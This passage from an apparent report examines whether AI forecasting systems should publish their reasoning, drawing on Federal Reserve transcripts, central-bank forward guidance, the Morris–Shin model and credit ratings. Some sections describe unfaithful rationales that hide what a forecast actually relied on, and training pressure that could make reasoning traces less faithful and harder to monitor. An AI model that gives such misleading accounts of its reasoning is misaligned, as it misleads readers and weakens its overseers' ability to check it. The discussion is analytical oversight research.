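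This reply is convincing when the reasons are enough to establish the conclusion, but in most forecasts they aren't. Four true facts in a rationale won't show whether the right probability is 7% or 20%, because that depends on how much weight each fact deserves. Readers who can't judge the weights themselves have to trust the system's, and an unfaithful rationale misinforms them about what those weights were.

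Checking the facts in a rationale also won't reveal an influence that the rationale leaves out. If a system copies a market price and then writes an accurate account of the polls, a checker will find no errors. But a reader who treats the forecast and the market price as separate evidence could become far too confident, because the forecast adds no information beyond the price.

Unfaithful reasons are a particular problem when circumstances change. People often read a forecast weeks after it is published and use the rationale to judge whether it still holds. If the stated reason a minister is safe is the coalition, they will watch the coalition. They may ignore a collapse in the market price that the system actually followed, even though rerunning it would now give a very different answer.

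There may be few facts that could settle forecasts such as AIRO's. One model could give 1.5% and another 7.5% after citing the same research, because their judgments differ. Their rationales would be useful mainly for showing where those judgments differ, and a rationale that doesn't give the model's actual reasons can't do that reliably.

A publisher could test a system's stated reasons by removing the fact behind each one, running the forecast again and publishing how far the probability moved. For the colds forecast, testing four reasons five times each would take 20 runs, and five more runs of the original question would show how much the answer varies by chance. At $8 a run, the test would cost $200, which is too much for a casual question but trivial for a forecast that might guide a $500 million project. The publisher should also try removing market prices and earlier forecasts, since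 a system may rely on them without saying so.

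## How publishing transcripts changed debate at the Federal Reserve

Rerunning a forecast without one of its facts can show whether that fact mattered, but not whether the system would have reasoned differently if nobody were going to read the result. There is little direct evidence of how having readers affects AI forecasts, but there is good evidence of how it affects people. In 1993 the members of the Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates learned that the public would eventually be able to read almost everything they said in their meetings.

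### Why the transcripts existed

The Federal Open Market Committee consists of the Federal Reserve's seven governors and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. Staff taped its meetings to help write the minutes, then recorded over the tapes. Most members did not know that the staff first transcribed the tapes and kept the transcripts. *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016), a history from the Kansas City Fed, traces this practice to 1976. The committee was fighting a lawsuit over its secrecy and had decided to stop writing detailed memoranda of its discussions. Its chairman, Arthur Burns, had the staff keep the transcripts in case they later had to write the memoranda.

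In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, was pressing the Fed to release videotapes of its meetings within about 60 days. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, told his colleagues about the transcripts on a conference call four days before they were due to testify. He opposed publication and told Congress that publishing could turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In November the Federal Open Market Committee nevertheless agreed to release the old transcripts after five years, and in early 1995 it formally adopted the same delay for new ones.

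Several members thought a three-year delay would be enough. According to Todd, the committee chose five years mainly because Greenspan and others thought it was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend against freedom of information requests. The choice is therefore not evidence of how long transcripts must stay private for people to speak freely.

The Fed already published its decisions and a summary of each discussion, so the new policy mostly changed how much of its reasoning it disclosed. But at almost the same time, in February 1994, the Fed began announcing rate changes immediately instead of weeks later. A simple comparison of meetings before and after 1993 could therefore mix up the effects of the two changes.

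### What members did differently

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) studied meetings from 1989 to 1997, about four years on each side of the change, and followed the 19 members who were serving when it happened. Economic theory suggested two effects. Members who expect outsiders to judge them might prepare more (the discipline effect), but they might also avoid standing out in case they are wrong (the conformity effect).

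Some measures were simple counts of words, statements, questions and numbers. To analyze content, the researchers used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Each of its 40 topics is a list of words with probabilities, and each member's contribution is a mixture of topics. Suppose "inflation" makes up 5% of the words in one topic and 1% in another, and a contribution is 60% about the first and 40% about the second. "Inflation" should then be about 3.4% of the words in that contribution (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1%). The program works backwards from the words members used to the topics and mixtures that best explain them. The researchers could then measure how many subjects a member covered and how closely these matched the rest of the committee's.

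They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members gave their views on the economy, usually from prepared remarks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare. Discipline should be easier to see in the first part, and conformity in the second.

Many other things changed in the 1990s, including the economy and the way the Fed edited its transcripts, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with experienced ones in the same meetings. Outsiders already have a good idea of how capable someone is after decades at the Fed, so a newcomer's reputation depends more on what the transcripts show. The last column of the table gives the additional change for a member with 20 years less experience than a colleague. Both columns are percentages of the average before the policy changed.

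| | Average change for all members | Additional change for a newer member |
|---|---|---|
| Economic discussion: numbers cited | +53% | +48% |
| Policy debate: numbers cited | +45% | +78% |
| Policy debate: statements made | −16% | −34% |
| Policy debate: questions asked | −29% | −52% |

In the policy debate, the average member made about 5.3 statements per meeting, down from 6.3, and asked about 1.0 questions, down from 1.4, but spoke about 30% more words. Members gave longer speeches and responded to each other less.

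Newer members also raised a wider range of subjects than their experienced colleagues in the economic discussion, which suggests that they had done more research. In the policy debate, however, they covered fewer subjects than veterans and kept closer to those that others discussed. In the model, their chance of not dissenting from Greenspan's proposal rose by about three percentage points relative to veterans.

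The evidence for better preparation is weaker than it looks in the table. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newer members' use of numbers in the economic discussion again appeared to rise by about 48%, even though nothing had changed at that date. That result was not statistically significant, and the researchers attributed it to noise, but noise that large makes the real figure less convincing. The result for numbers in the policy debate is more convincing, because the same check showed a fall of 27% there. Citing more numbers is also only an indirect sign of preparation, because a member can add statistics to a speech to look well informed.

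### Whether the committee reasoned better

Hansen and colleagues conclude that the net effect was probably positive, because newer members became more influential. They measured influence by whether the subjects a member raised came up later in other people's remarks, with more weight for influential people. Newer members' influence on what Greenspan said at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They add that this doesn't show that monetary policy improved.

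Conformity could explain part of this result. If a newcomer repeats Greenspan's concerns at one meeting and he returns to them at the next, the newcomer will seem to have influenced him. A better test measures influence within a single meeting, by comparing members' prepared remarks on the economy with the policy debate that followed. Newer members' influence on the whole committee also rose on this test, by 2% to 7%, but the evidence that they influenced Greenspan was weak.

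An earlier study of the same change, *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008), emphasised its drawbacks. Formal votes were nearly always close to unanimous, so the study looked at whether members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals during the discussion. Members became less willing to disagree once they knew about the transcripts. In their 2004 working paper, Meade and Stasavage report that this was true both of the current interest rate and of the committee's leaning about future changes.

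Both studies found signs of conformity, but they made different comparisons. Meade and Stasavage compared the committee before and after the change and did not try to measure preparation. Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent to compare newcomers with veterans, and found a difference in the expected direction that was not statistically significant. This leaves some doubt about whether concern for reputation explains the fall in dissent.

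A fall in dissent could also be an improvement, if members had been dissenting because of fixed biases. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) examined this possibility in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, using 5,570 policy recommendations from 1970 to 2008. Governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time before the change, and this rate fell by about ten percentage points afterwards. The rate for regional presidents fell by less than half as much. The researchers estimate that when members expected publication, they gave the right recommendation more often overall, though less often in booms. The improvement came mainly from members suppressing their usual preference for high or low rates to look competent and unbiased.

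This is the most direct evidence that publication improved the committee's advice, but it relies heavily on a model. Nobody can observe which recommendation was right, so the researchers infer it from economic conditions and the pattern of members' recommendations. They also found that regional presidents' positions became more sensitive to unemployment in their own districts. Members seem to have adapted to the differing wishes of the people who would judge them.

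### Training a model to write for readers

Publishing a language model's rationales can change how later versions reason, through training. If a developer rewards reasoning that readers like, the next version will produce more of it, whether or not it leads to better forecasts. Publication can't change how the current model reasoned when it wrote a rationale, and the model has no career to protect.

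*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper about overseeing AI systems by reading their reasoning traces, warns that rewarding a trace directly may make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions. The paper also describes how this can happen indirectly. If the people who rate a model's answers can see its trace, the trace may influence their ratings. Developers often train a second model to imitate such ratings and use it to reward the first, so a preference for attractive reasoning can enter the training even if nobody scores the trace. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure its size for forecasting systems.

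Suppose a forecasting company shows customers two rationales for each question and trains its system on the ones they prefer. Raters in the Good Judgment Project favoured longer rationales, so the system would probably learn to write more. It might also learn to leave out false starts. A trace that includes a mistake and its correction from 60% to 30% may look less competent than one that goes straight to 30%, but it gives a checker much more information.

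Rewarding only accuracy would avoid this problem but could make the traces harder to read. In earlier research cited in the paper, models trained only on results drifted away from readable English. A company may therefore have to choose between a readable trace and one that hasn't been polished for readers.

The discipline effect could still apply to the company, whose staff do have reputations. Staff who know that outsiders will check the rationales have a reason to make the system verify its sources and to correct contradictions before publication. They could also feel pressure to conform if an unusual forecast would embarrass the company, but publishing the forecast without a rationale would create much of that pressure anyway. A published rationale might even reduce it by letting the company explain why it disagrees with everyone else.

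Hansen and colleagues suggest separating free discussion from prepared explanation, as the Bank of England does. Its rate-setters debate freely on one day and read out prepared statements on another. After eight years, the bank publishes transcripts of the prepared statements but not of the debate. A forecasting company could similarly keep the trace private, avoid rewarding the system for how the trace looks, and publish a separate rationale. This would protect the trace, but the public would see only the text written for them. In the forecast of the Nigerian lecturers' strike, the important condition was in the trace but not in the rationale.

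### Publishing the reasoning later

Delayed publication is another compromise, but Fed members changed how they spoke even though nobody outside would read the transcripts for at least five years. The delay kept their remarks from moving markets or attracting immediate political pressure, but members still cared about their reputations. They might have changed more under Gonzalez's proposal to release videotapes sooner, but no study has compared the two delays.

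Delaying publication of an AI forecast's reasoning would make it harder for interested parties to use the reasoning to manipulate the current forecast, and would give competitors older material to copy. It would not reduce training pressure, since a developer can polish a trace to be published next year as easily as one to be published today. Only a decision not to reward how the trace looks would reduce that pressure, and outsiders would find it hard to check that the company had kept to it.

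Delayed publication hurts people who have to act before the release. Todd gives an example from the period when the Fed published even its decisions late. Its record of the December 1990 meeting came out on 8 February 1991 and described a slight easing of policy. By then the Fed had cut rates three times, by a total of one percentage point. Professional investors could work out much of this by watching the Fed's trading desk, while ordinary readers had to wait. Delaying the publication of AI rationales could create a similar divide if paying customers saw them immediately.

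Delaying publication might also have prevented some of the corrections to the US Democracy Threat Index, because Bright Line Watch found the evidence for them in rationales published while the questions were still open.

Old reasoning is still useful for research. In a column, Gorodnichenko uses past Fed transcripts to show that policymakers' disagreements came more from different beliefs about how monetary policy works than from disputes about the data. The committee's unanimous-sounding statements had hidden this. Old AI reasoning traces could similarly show whether two systems disagreed because they found different facts or interpreted the same facts differently. But AI systems change much faster than central banks, so a trace released after five years would probably describe a system no longer in use.

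According to Federal Reserve History's *Transparency*, the Fed now publishes minutes after a few weeks, without naming individual speakers, and full transcripts after five years. A forecasting company could similarly publish the probability, the main facts and the sources immediately, then release whatever reasoning trace it has when the question resolves. The wait would usually be weeks or months, but for a question about 2040 it would be 14 years, so long-range forecasts would need a fixed release date instead.

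Notes on the Crises (2026), a publication critical of the Fed, argues that without Gonzalez's pressure the public might never have seen the transcripts. The agreed five-year delay can stretch to six years because the Fed releases a whole calendar year of transcripts at once, on no set day. The company should announce its own release date in advance.

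## How markets respond when central banks explain their forecasts

Investors care more about what a central bank will do next than about transcripts of how it reasoned years ago. Many central banks now offer forward guidance, which means public statements about their likely future interest rates. The guidance can be a number, such as a projected rate for the end of next year, or an explanation of what would lead the bank to raise or cut rates. Market interest rates react within minutes, so economists can measure the effect of these forecasts unusually well. It is harder to separate the effect of the number from the effect of the explanation, because central banks usually publish both on the same day.

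### Forecasts and promises

If a central bank announces that it expects to keep its interest rate near zero for two years, a company could take this as a forecast that the economy will be weak, and invest less. The company could also take it as a promise to keep borrowing cheap even if the economy recovers early, and invest more. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, call the forecast "Delphic", after the oracle at Delphi, and the promise "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

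Odyssean promises are hard to believe. According to a conference draft of the paper, the central bank is promising to depart from the policy it would normally prefer, so it will be tempted to break its promise and raise rates once the economy has recovered.

It is often unclear whether a real announcement is a forecast or a promise. In August 2011 the Fed said that economic conditions were "likely to warrant" exceptionally low rates at least through mid-2013. This was worded as a forecast, but many people hoped it was a promise. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, estimate that a simple policy rule would have worked better than the Fed's guidance in the first years after the financial crisis. From late 2011, however, the promises in the guidance (its Odyssean part) appear to have boosted the economy and moved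 inflation closer to the Fed's target. These estimates depend on a model to separate the promises from the forecasts.

A central bank's explanation helps the public tell whether it is predicting interest rates or committing to them. Explaining an AI system's forecasts lacks this major benefit, because the system doesn't set interest rates and its forecasts of them can only be Delphic (pure predictions).

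### What central banks publish

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand began publishing a projected path for interest rates in 1997. Norway's central bank followed in 2005 and Sweden's in 2007. Norway's central bank also publishes a breakdown of what has changed its path since the previous report. If the projected rate for next year has risen by 0.3 percentage points, for example, the breakdown might attribute +0.4 to stronger demand, +0.1 to higher interest rates abroad and −0.2 to a stronger currency. A reader who disagrees about demand can see roughly how much that would change the projected rate. FutureSearch's explanation of its colds forecast doesn't let readers do this.

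A central bank can be bad at forecasting the interest rate it sets. For much of the 2010s, Sweden's central bank projected increases that never happened. In 2011 investors expected much lower rates than the bank projected, and their expectations were more accurate.

The Fed has published its "dot plot" four times a year since 2012. Up to 19 policymakers each anonymously give the interest rate they think will be appropriate at the end of the current year and each of the next few years. They also forecast growth, unemployment and inflation, but the dots do not show how a policymaker's economic forecasts affect their view of rates (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*). The public can't tell whether the person with the highest inflation forecast is also the one who wants the highest rate.

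The Fed's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, thinks forward guidance ties policymakers to a path even when the data change. In June 2026, at his first meeting in charge, he submitted no interest-rate projection and announced a review of the Fed's communications. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the Fed also cut its statement from 341 words to 132 and removed any hint about its next move. The Federal Reserve (2026) released new projections in September, again without any from Warsh. The review was still under way at the end of November.

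The Fed will also vote on rates less often. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh said that one of the eight meetings in 2027, and probably two in 2028, would be only for discussing strategy. Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026) quotes William English, a former Fed official, as saying that a committee that meets very often has less need to explain itself because its next decision will come soon. Voting less often and explaining less could therefore leave investors uncertain about rates for longer.

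The Bank of England has moved towards explaining more. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chairman, reviewed its forecasting at its request. The Bank's central forecast assumed that interest rates would follow the path markets expected. If it showed inflation falling below the target, readers had to infer that the Bank thought this path was too high. According to Aikman and Barwell (2026), Bernanke recommended giving this forecast less emphasis and making more use of scenarios. He left open whether the Bank should publish its preferred path for rates or a dot plot.

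In November 2025 the Bank responded with a package of changes (Bailey, 2025). Each member of its rate-setting committee now explains their own view in a signed paragraph, and the Bank's report includes detailed scenarios showing how interest rates might respond. The Bank went further in April 2026, when its report contained only scenarios and no central forecast (Taylor, 2026).

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (November 2026) again had a baseline forecast and two alternative scenarios. It explains the decision to raise the rate to 4% through two "key policy judgements". The first is that enough inflationary pressure is on its way to justify an increase, even though there is little evidence so far that higher energy prices have spread to wages and other prices. The second is that future decisions will depend on how strong that pressure turns out to be. The report adds that policy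 is "not on a pre-set path".

### How a public forecast can make people less accurate

Economists disagree about whether publishing more information always helps. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) makes the best-known argument that publishing more can do harm, using a model that doesn't require anyone to be irrational.

Suppose many people each have to choose a number, such as a price for a bond. Each wants to be close to the true value and close to what others choose. The weight they put on matching others is r, which lies between 0 and 1. Each person's best choice is then:

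(1 − r) × their estimate of the true value + r × their estimate of the average choice

Everyone sees the same public signal, which equals the true value plus a random error. Each person also sees a private signal with an independent error. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise signal is usually closer to the truth. The public signal has precision α, and each private signal has precision β. People who cared only about the truth would weight the signals by their precision, giving the public one a weight of α ÷ (α + β).

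But the public signal also helps predict what others will choose, because they have all seen it. Suppose everyone gives their private signal a weight of k and the public signal a weight of 1 − k. The private errors cancel out across many people, so the average choice is k times the true value plus 1 − k times the public signal. If we put this into the rule above, the best weight for one person to give their private signal is β(1 − r + rk) ÷ (α + β). Everyone follows the same rule, so this must equal k, which gives:

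k = β(1 − r) ÷ [α + β(1 − r)]

People behave as if the precision of their private signal were β(1 − r) instead of its true value, β. If r is 0.75, they treat the signal as a quarter as precise as it is.

Morris and Shin measure welfare by how close people's choices are to the true value. Matching others doesn't count, because in the model one person's gain from it is another's loss. The average squared error is the public weight squared divided by α, plus the private weight squared divided by β. Welfare is the negative of this:

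Welfare = −[α + β(1 − r)²] ÷ [α + β(1 − r)]²

The table shows the results when r = 0.75 and β = 1.

| Precision of the public signal (α) | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0% | 0% | −1.00 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 17% | −1.25 |
| 0.125 | 11% | 33% | −1.33 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | −1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | −0.68 |

A weak public signal makes people less accurate than no signal, because they give it more than three times the weight they should. People also rely too much on a strong signal, but it still makes them more accurate. With these numbers, the signal reduces accuracy when it is less than half as precise as what each person already knows.

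Participants in the hiring experiment also gave too little weight to what only they knew, but apparently because the AI's reasoning persuaded them. In the Morris–Shin model, people neglect their own information because they know that others are watching the public signal. Checking the reasoning would not fix this, since a trader who spots a mistake may still expect other traders to follow the forecast.

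In the model, people also have less reason to collect private information, since they use it less. This could be a serious problem for prediction markets. If traders rely on an AI forecast instead of doing research, the market price will contain less new information. Many AI systems use those prices as inputs, so the next forecast could be worse too.

### Svensson's reply

The economist Lars Svensson argued in a 2006 reply that Morris and Shin's model supports transparency. In the model, more precise public information reduces welfare only if its precision, α, is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r)β, where β is the precision of each person's private information and r is the weight people put on matching what others do. This limit is highest when r is 0.75, where it equals one eighth of β. If r is 0.5 or less, more precise public information never reduces welfare. A public signal at least as precise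 as one person's private signal is always better than none. Central banks employ hundreds of economists, so their forecasts are unlikely to be less than an eighth as precise as what an ordinary investor knows.

Morris and Shin, with Hui Tong, defended their warning in a reply to Svensson (2006). Their original paper already contained one good reason to keep taking it seriously, which applies if society cares about the average choice rather than each person's. With enough people, independent private errors cancel out, but the error in the public signal doesn't, because everyone shares it. In the example above with α = 1, publishing the signal reduces each person's average squared error from 1 to 0.68, but raises that of the average choice from 0 to 0.64.

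An AI forecast could make every member of a crowd more accurate but the crowd's median less accurate, which matters to anyone who uses that median as a forecast. The result is extreme because the model assumes that private errors are independent. In reality, people read the same newspapers and make many of the same mistakes, which a good public forecast can correct.

Other economists have changed the model's assumptions. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, confirm that wanting to match others makes people more sensitive to public information, which makes the economy more volatile. But whether this is bad depends on whether matching has real benefits, as when companies need to agree on a technical standard. Angeletos, Iovino and La'O (2011), in *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information*, find that the lessons of the Morris–Shin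 model do not apply to a standard model of booms and recessions.

Svensson's argument seems to hold for most AI forecasts. A system that is about as accurate as superforecasters is more accurate than most of its readers, so publishing its probability should usually help them. The main exceptions are readers with inside knowledge and types of questions that the systems forecast poorly, such as conditional ones.

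But the model assumes that people know how precise the public signal is, and a rationale can change what they believe about that. If it shows that the forecast depends on one old news story, readers will rightly give the forecast less weight. If it only makes a weak forecast sound convincing, it could do much more harm than the forecast would alone. Suppose the signal's precision is 0.05, but a persuasive explanation leads everyone to believe that it is 1. They would give the signal a weight of 80%, and welfare would fall from −1.25 to −12.84.

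### Whether markets respond to the numbers or the reasons

The best recent evidence on published interest-rate projections is the Chicago Fed's *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026), which covers 2015 to 2026. It compares the median projection with investors' survey forecasts of that median. When the median was 0.25 percentage points higher than expected, market interest rates for the projected date rose by only about 0.05 points on the day of release. Investors clearly don't treat the projections as promises, since a promise that everyone believed would have moved rates by the full 0.25 points.

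The researchers then asked why the dots move markets. Investors might be learning that the Fed expects a stronger economy, or learning how it would respond to given economic conditions (its reaction function). To separate these, the researchers controlled for surprises in the growth and inflation forecasts that the Fed publishes at the same time. The response to the dots fell only slightly, from 0.23 to 0.20 points for each point of surprise. The researchers conclude that the reaction function probably matters more. However, two forecasts can't capture everything the Fed believes about the economy, so some of the remaining effect could come from its outlook.

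The study also allows a rough comparison of the dots with the chair's spoken explanation, because the Fed releases the dots half an hour before the chair's press conference. For each point of surprise in the dots, market rates moved by 0.20 points in a 30-minute window around the release and by 0.22 points over the whole day, so the press conference didn't consistently strengthen or reverse the effect of the dots. It may still have affected rates a great deal. The surprise in the dots, together with earlier market movements, explained 39% of the variation in rates in the short window but only 14% over the day, so rates moved for many other reasons, probably including the chair's remarks.

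Recent changes in policy provide weaker evidence. On the day of Warsh's much shorter statement in June, the ten-year government bond yield rose from 4.43% to 4.49% and the S&P 500 share index fell by 1.2%. Some analysts told Rugaber that saying less would make markets more volatile, and one estimated that mortgage rates might end up a quarter of a percentage point higher. But investors may have been reacting to the new interest-rate projections the Fed released that day, in which half of the policymakers who submitted them expected to raise rates in 2026.

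The Bank of England's April report gave scenarios but no central forecast, so it comes close to a test of publishing reasons without a number. According to Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026), markets lowered the number of rate increases they expected by the end of the year from three to 2.6, and lowered their estimate of the chance of an increase in June from 70% to about 60%. Investors evidently did not need a central forecast to change their minds, but they also learned how the committee had voted, so the scenarios may not have caused the change.

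Investors like the signed paragraphs. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting* (2025) records agreement that the paragraphs clarified members' different views and reaction functions. Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026) used them to show that members who had all voted for an increase disagreed about what should happen next. The vote alone would not have shown this, much as a median of several AI forecasts doesn't show why they differ. Still, people can find an explanation useful without forecasting any better, and nobody has tested whether the paragraphs improved investors' predictions.

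Markets also respond differently to different kinds of explanation. *Can More Public Information Raise Uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) compared guidance from central banks in several countries. Some banks tied their plans to economic conditions, some to a calendar date, and some to neither. Guidance generally made bond yields react less to economic news, as one would expect if investors already had a good idea of the bank's plans. But guidance that named a date in the near future made yields react more.

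Their explanation is that investors also learn from market prices. When the central bank publishes a forecast, investors rely less on their own information, so prices reflect less of it. A slightly informative forecast can therefore leave investors more uncertain than before, while a precise enough one makes them more certain. This resembles the Morris–Shin model but doesn't depend on people wanting to match each other, so it could apply even to readers who care only about being right.

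### Whether markets remember the conditions

Central banks worry that people will remember a forecast without its conditions. The usual example is from 2013, when the Fed was buying $85 billion of bonds a month to stimulate the economy. In May its chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the Fed might soon slow these purchases. In June he said that if the economy developed as expected, the Fed would start buying less later that year and stop around the middle of 2014, when unemployment would probably be about 7%.

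Bernanke stressed that the plan depended on the data and that interest rate increases were still far off. But the ten-year bond yield rose from about 1.7% at the start of May to nearly 3% in early September, and investors began to expect the first rate increase sooner. They may reasonably have concluded that the Fed was less committed to stimulating the economy than they had thought, so their reaction doesn't prove that they ignored the conditions.

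The market's reaction in September is better evidence. The economy had been weaker than the Fed hoped, and the Fed left its purchases unchanged. Yields fell sharply, which suggests that many investors had expected the reduction to go ahead anyway. The earlier rise in yields was one of the Fed's reasons for waiting, since higher borrowing costs were slowing the economy. The announcement had therefore helped to delay the reduction.

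*Anchored to the Dot Plot* (Engstrom, 2026), a more systematic study, reaches a similar conclusion about the dots. Engstrom found that when the Fed publishes them, they beat surveys of professional forecasters and several market measures at many horizons. But the Fed updates them only once a quarter, and private forecasters stay too close to them after new information arrives. In December 2021 the median policymaker expected rates to rise gradually. Data in early 2022 pointed to a much faster rise, but private forecasts were slow to move away from the old dots. Engstrom found a weaker version of the same pattern in market prices.

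This is consistent with the Chicago Fed's finding that markets respond very little to new dots, because in both studies expectations move too slowly. The Chicago Fed estimates that after a surprise of 0.25 points, market rates rise by 0.05 points at first and by about 0.18 points after two quarters, which roughly matches the eventual rise in the Fed's actual rate. Investors seem to give new dots too little weight and old dots too much. The conclusion about new dots is less secure because the long-run estimates are uncertain.

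Stating how uncertain a forecast is doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to Money and Banking's *Dot-ology*, the Fed's median projection in December 2018 for the interest rate at the end of 2021 was 3.1%, with a 70% confidence interval from 0.7% to 5.5%. The pandemic pushed the actual rate close to zero, below even that wide range. The Fed then published these intervals three weeks after the projections, but since December 2020 it has released both on the same day.

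The date a forecast refers to can also mislead people. *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site JRJ, describes a proposal by Jon Hilsenrath, a visiting scholar at Duke University, for Federal Reserve policymakers to project interest rates exactly 12 months ahead. Their projections, shown as dots on a chart, currently refer to the end of a calendar year. By September, investors therefore tend to read the dots as promises, and policymakers tend to squeeze their changes into the last few months. Hilsenrath counted 39 major turning points in policy since 2007, and about two thirds of them came late in the year.

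Many AI forecasts have fixed deadlines. If an event has a steady 10% chance of happening each year, a forecast for "by 31 December" will fall from 10% in January to about 2% at the start of November because less time remains. Readers who see only the number could think the underlying risk has fallen.

### What households learn

Most readers of public AI forecasts are not bond traders, so it also matters what ordinary people learn from a central bank. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022) tested this in *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*. They asked thousands of Americans how much inflation they expected, gave randomly chosen groups different information, and then asked again.

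People who read the Fed's whole one-page policy statement, which included its reasoning, changed their expectations by about as much, on average, as people who were told only that the Fed's inflation target is 2%. Those who read a newspaper article about the Fed's meeting changed theirs by about half as much.

The statement also mentions the 2% target, so people may have noticed that number and skipped the rest. The experiment measured how far people's expectations moved, not whether they understood the Fed's reasons or could have used them later when circumstances changed. The result for the newspaper article may be the most useful one for AI companies, because most people will hear about a forecast through the news. If the rationale contains an important condition, the company should put it in the same sentence as the probability, where a journalist is most likely to copy it.

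### What carries over to AI forecasters

Traders care about the Fed's reaction function because the Fed will act on it. An AI company's equivalent is a rule for how its forecast will change, such as "if unemployment rises above 5%, we expect to put the chance of a rate cut at 80%". Readers can learn from this how the system weighs the evidence, but it gives them no direct information about what the Fed will do. An AI's explanation of an interest-rate forecast should therefore move markets less than the Fed's own explanation would. The exception would be if many traders came to use the same system, since each would then have a reason to predict its next forecast.

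A company can still make promises about its own behaviour, such as rerunning a forecast every week or whenever one of the stated conditions changes, and outsiders could check whether it kept them. This would also help with the anchoring that Engstrom found. The Fed can't easily ask 19 policymakers for new projections every week, but an AI system can produce a new forecast for a few dollars. Once an important fact has changed, the forecast's page could show a prominent warning or remove the number until the system has run again.

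English's point about the Fed also applies to AI forecasts. Explaining what would change a forecast is most valuable when readers must wait a long time for the next one. Readers can simply check the new number if a company updates its probability every hour, but most of the forecasts in this report are published only once, so readers need to know those conditions to judge whether the old number still holds.

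The harm a shared forecast could do depends on how much its readers want to match each other. A farmer choosing what to plant mostly wants to be right about the weather, so r is close to zero and a public forecast can only help. A trader who plans to sell a bond next week has to consider what other traders will think it is worth. In forecasting tournaments that reward only the top few places, competitors may want to differ from each other. Morris and Shin show that people who want to differ give too much weight to their private information, so a public forecast would be less likely to crowd it out.

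AI forecasting companies could easily run experiments on whether to publish their reasons, which central banks can't do because too much depends on each announcement. For questions that also trade on a busy prediction market, a company could publish the probability first and the rationale an hour later for a random half of the questions, and reverse the order for the rest. The price movement after each release would show how much traders learned from it, and the outcomes would show whether they were right to change their minds.

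## What disclosure did to credit ratings

Credit rating agencies are more like AI forecasting companies than central banks are, because they sell forecasts about others, while central banks forecast interest rates they set themselves. A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, from AAA (the safest) down to C, with D for debts already in default. Standard & Poor's (S&P) rates the probability of default. Moody's rates the expected loss, which also depends on how much lenders would lose. A 4% chance of losing half the money, for example, is an expected loss of 2%.

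Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave banks the software behind many of their ratings. Since the crisis, the law has required the agencies to explain each rating in writing.

### Why the letters matter so much

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue about 98% of credit ratings. Before the crash of 1929, rating agencies earned their money from investors who subscribed. Since 1970 they have charged the issuer, the organisation selling the debt. The subcommittee compares this to a house seller choosing the appraiser on the buyer's behalf.

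Under American law, many banks, insurers and pension funds could hold only limited amounts of debt rated below BBB−, or had to keep more capital against it. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) cites a count of at least 44 Securities and Exchange Commission rules and forms that used ratings in 2008, and a survey in which 75% of pension plan sponsors and investment managers had a minimum rating for the bonds they bought. While a donor who disagrees with FutureSearch's 7% forecast about colds can ignore it, a pension fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds (BBB− or better) can't ignore a downgrade to BB, even if it finds the agency's reasons weak.

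These rules also gave investors less reason to read the explanation, since only the letter rating decided whether they could buy. S&P calculated that only 0.04% of the mortgage-backed securities it had first rated AAA had defaulted by September 2007, which seemed to justify trusting the ratings. But that record came mostly from years of rising house prices, so it was little guide to what would happen when prices fell.

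### How the agencies rated pools of debt

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from a pool of home loans. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pays them from a pool of bonds, loans or mortgage-backed securities. A CDO made up of company loans is called a CLO. The arranger, usually an investment bank, divides the investors' claims into layers called tranches. The bottom tranche absorbs losses first, so the top one can be fairly safe even if the loans in the pool are risky.

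Benmelech and Dlugosz explain how S&P decided whether a tranche was safe enough for a given rating. Suppose 3% of A-rated company bonds default within ten years. S&P would simulate the pool many times and find the default rate that the pool exceeded in only 3% of the simulations. A tranche could earn an A if it would still pay investors in full at that rate. The AAA standard was much stricter. For a pool with an average maturity of seven years, the chance of exceeding the default rate a tranche had to withstand could be no more than 0.14%. The median AAA tranche in their sample of CLOs had to survive the default of about 41% of the pool.

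Any estimate of such an unlikely outcome depends heavily on how often loans default together. The former head of S&P's CDO group told the Senate subcommittee that the agency had set this correlation at 40 out of 100 for mortgage-backed securities, and that the crisis showed it should have been 80 or 90.

### How an arranger could use the model

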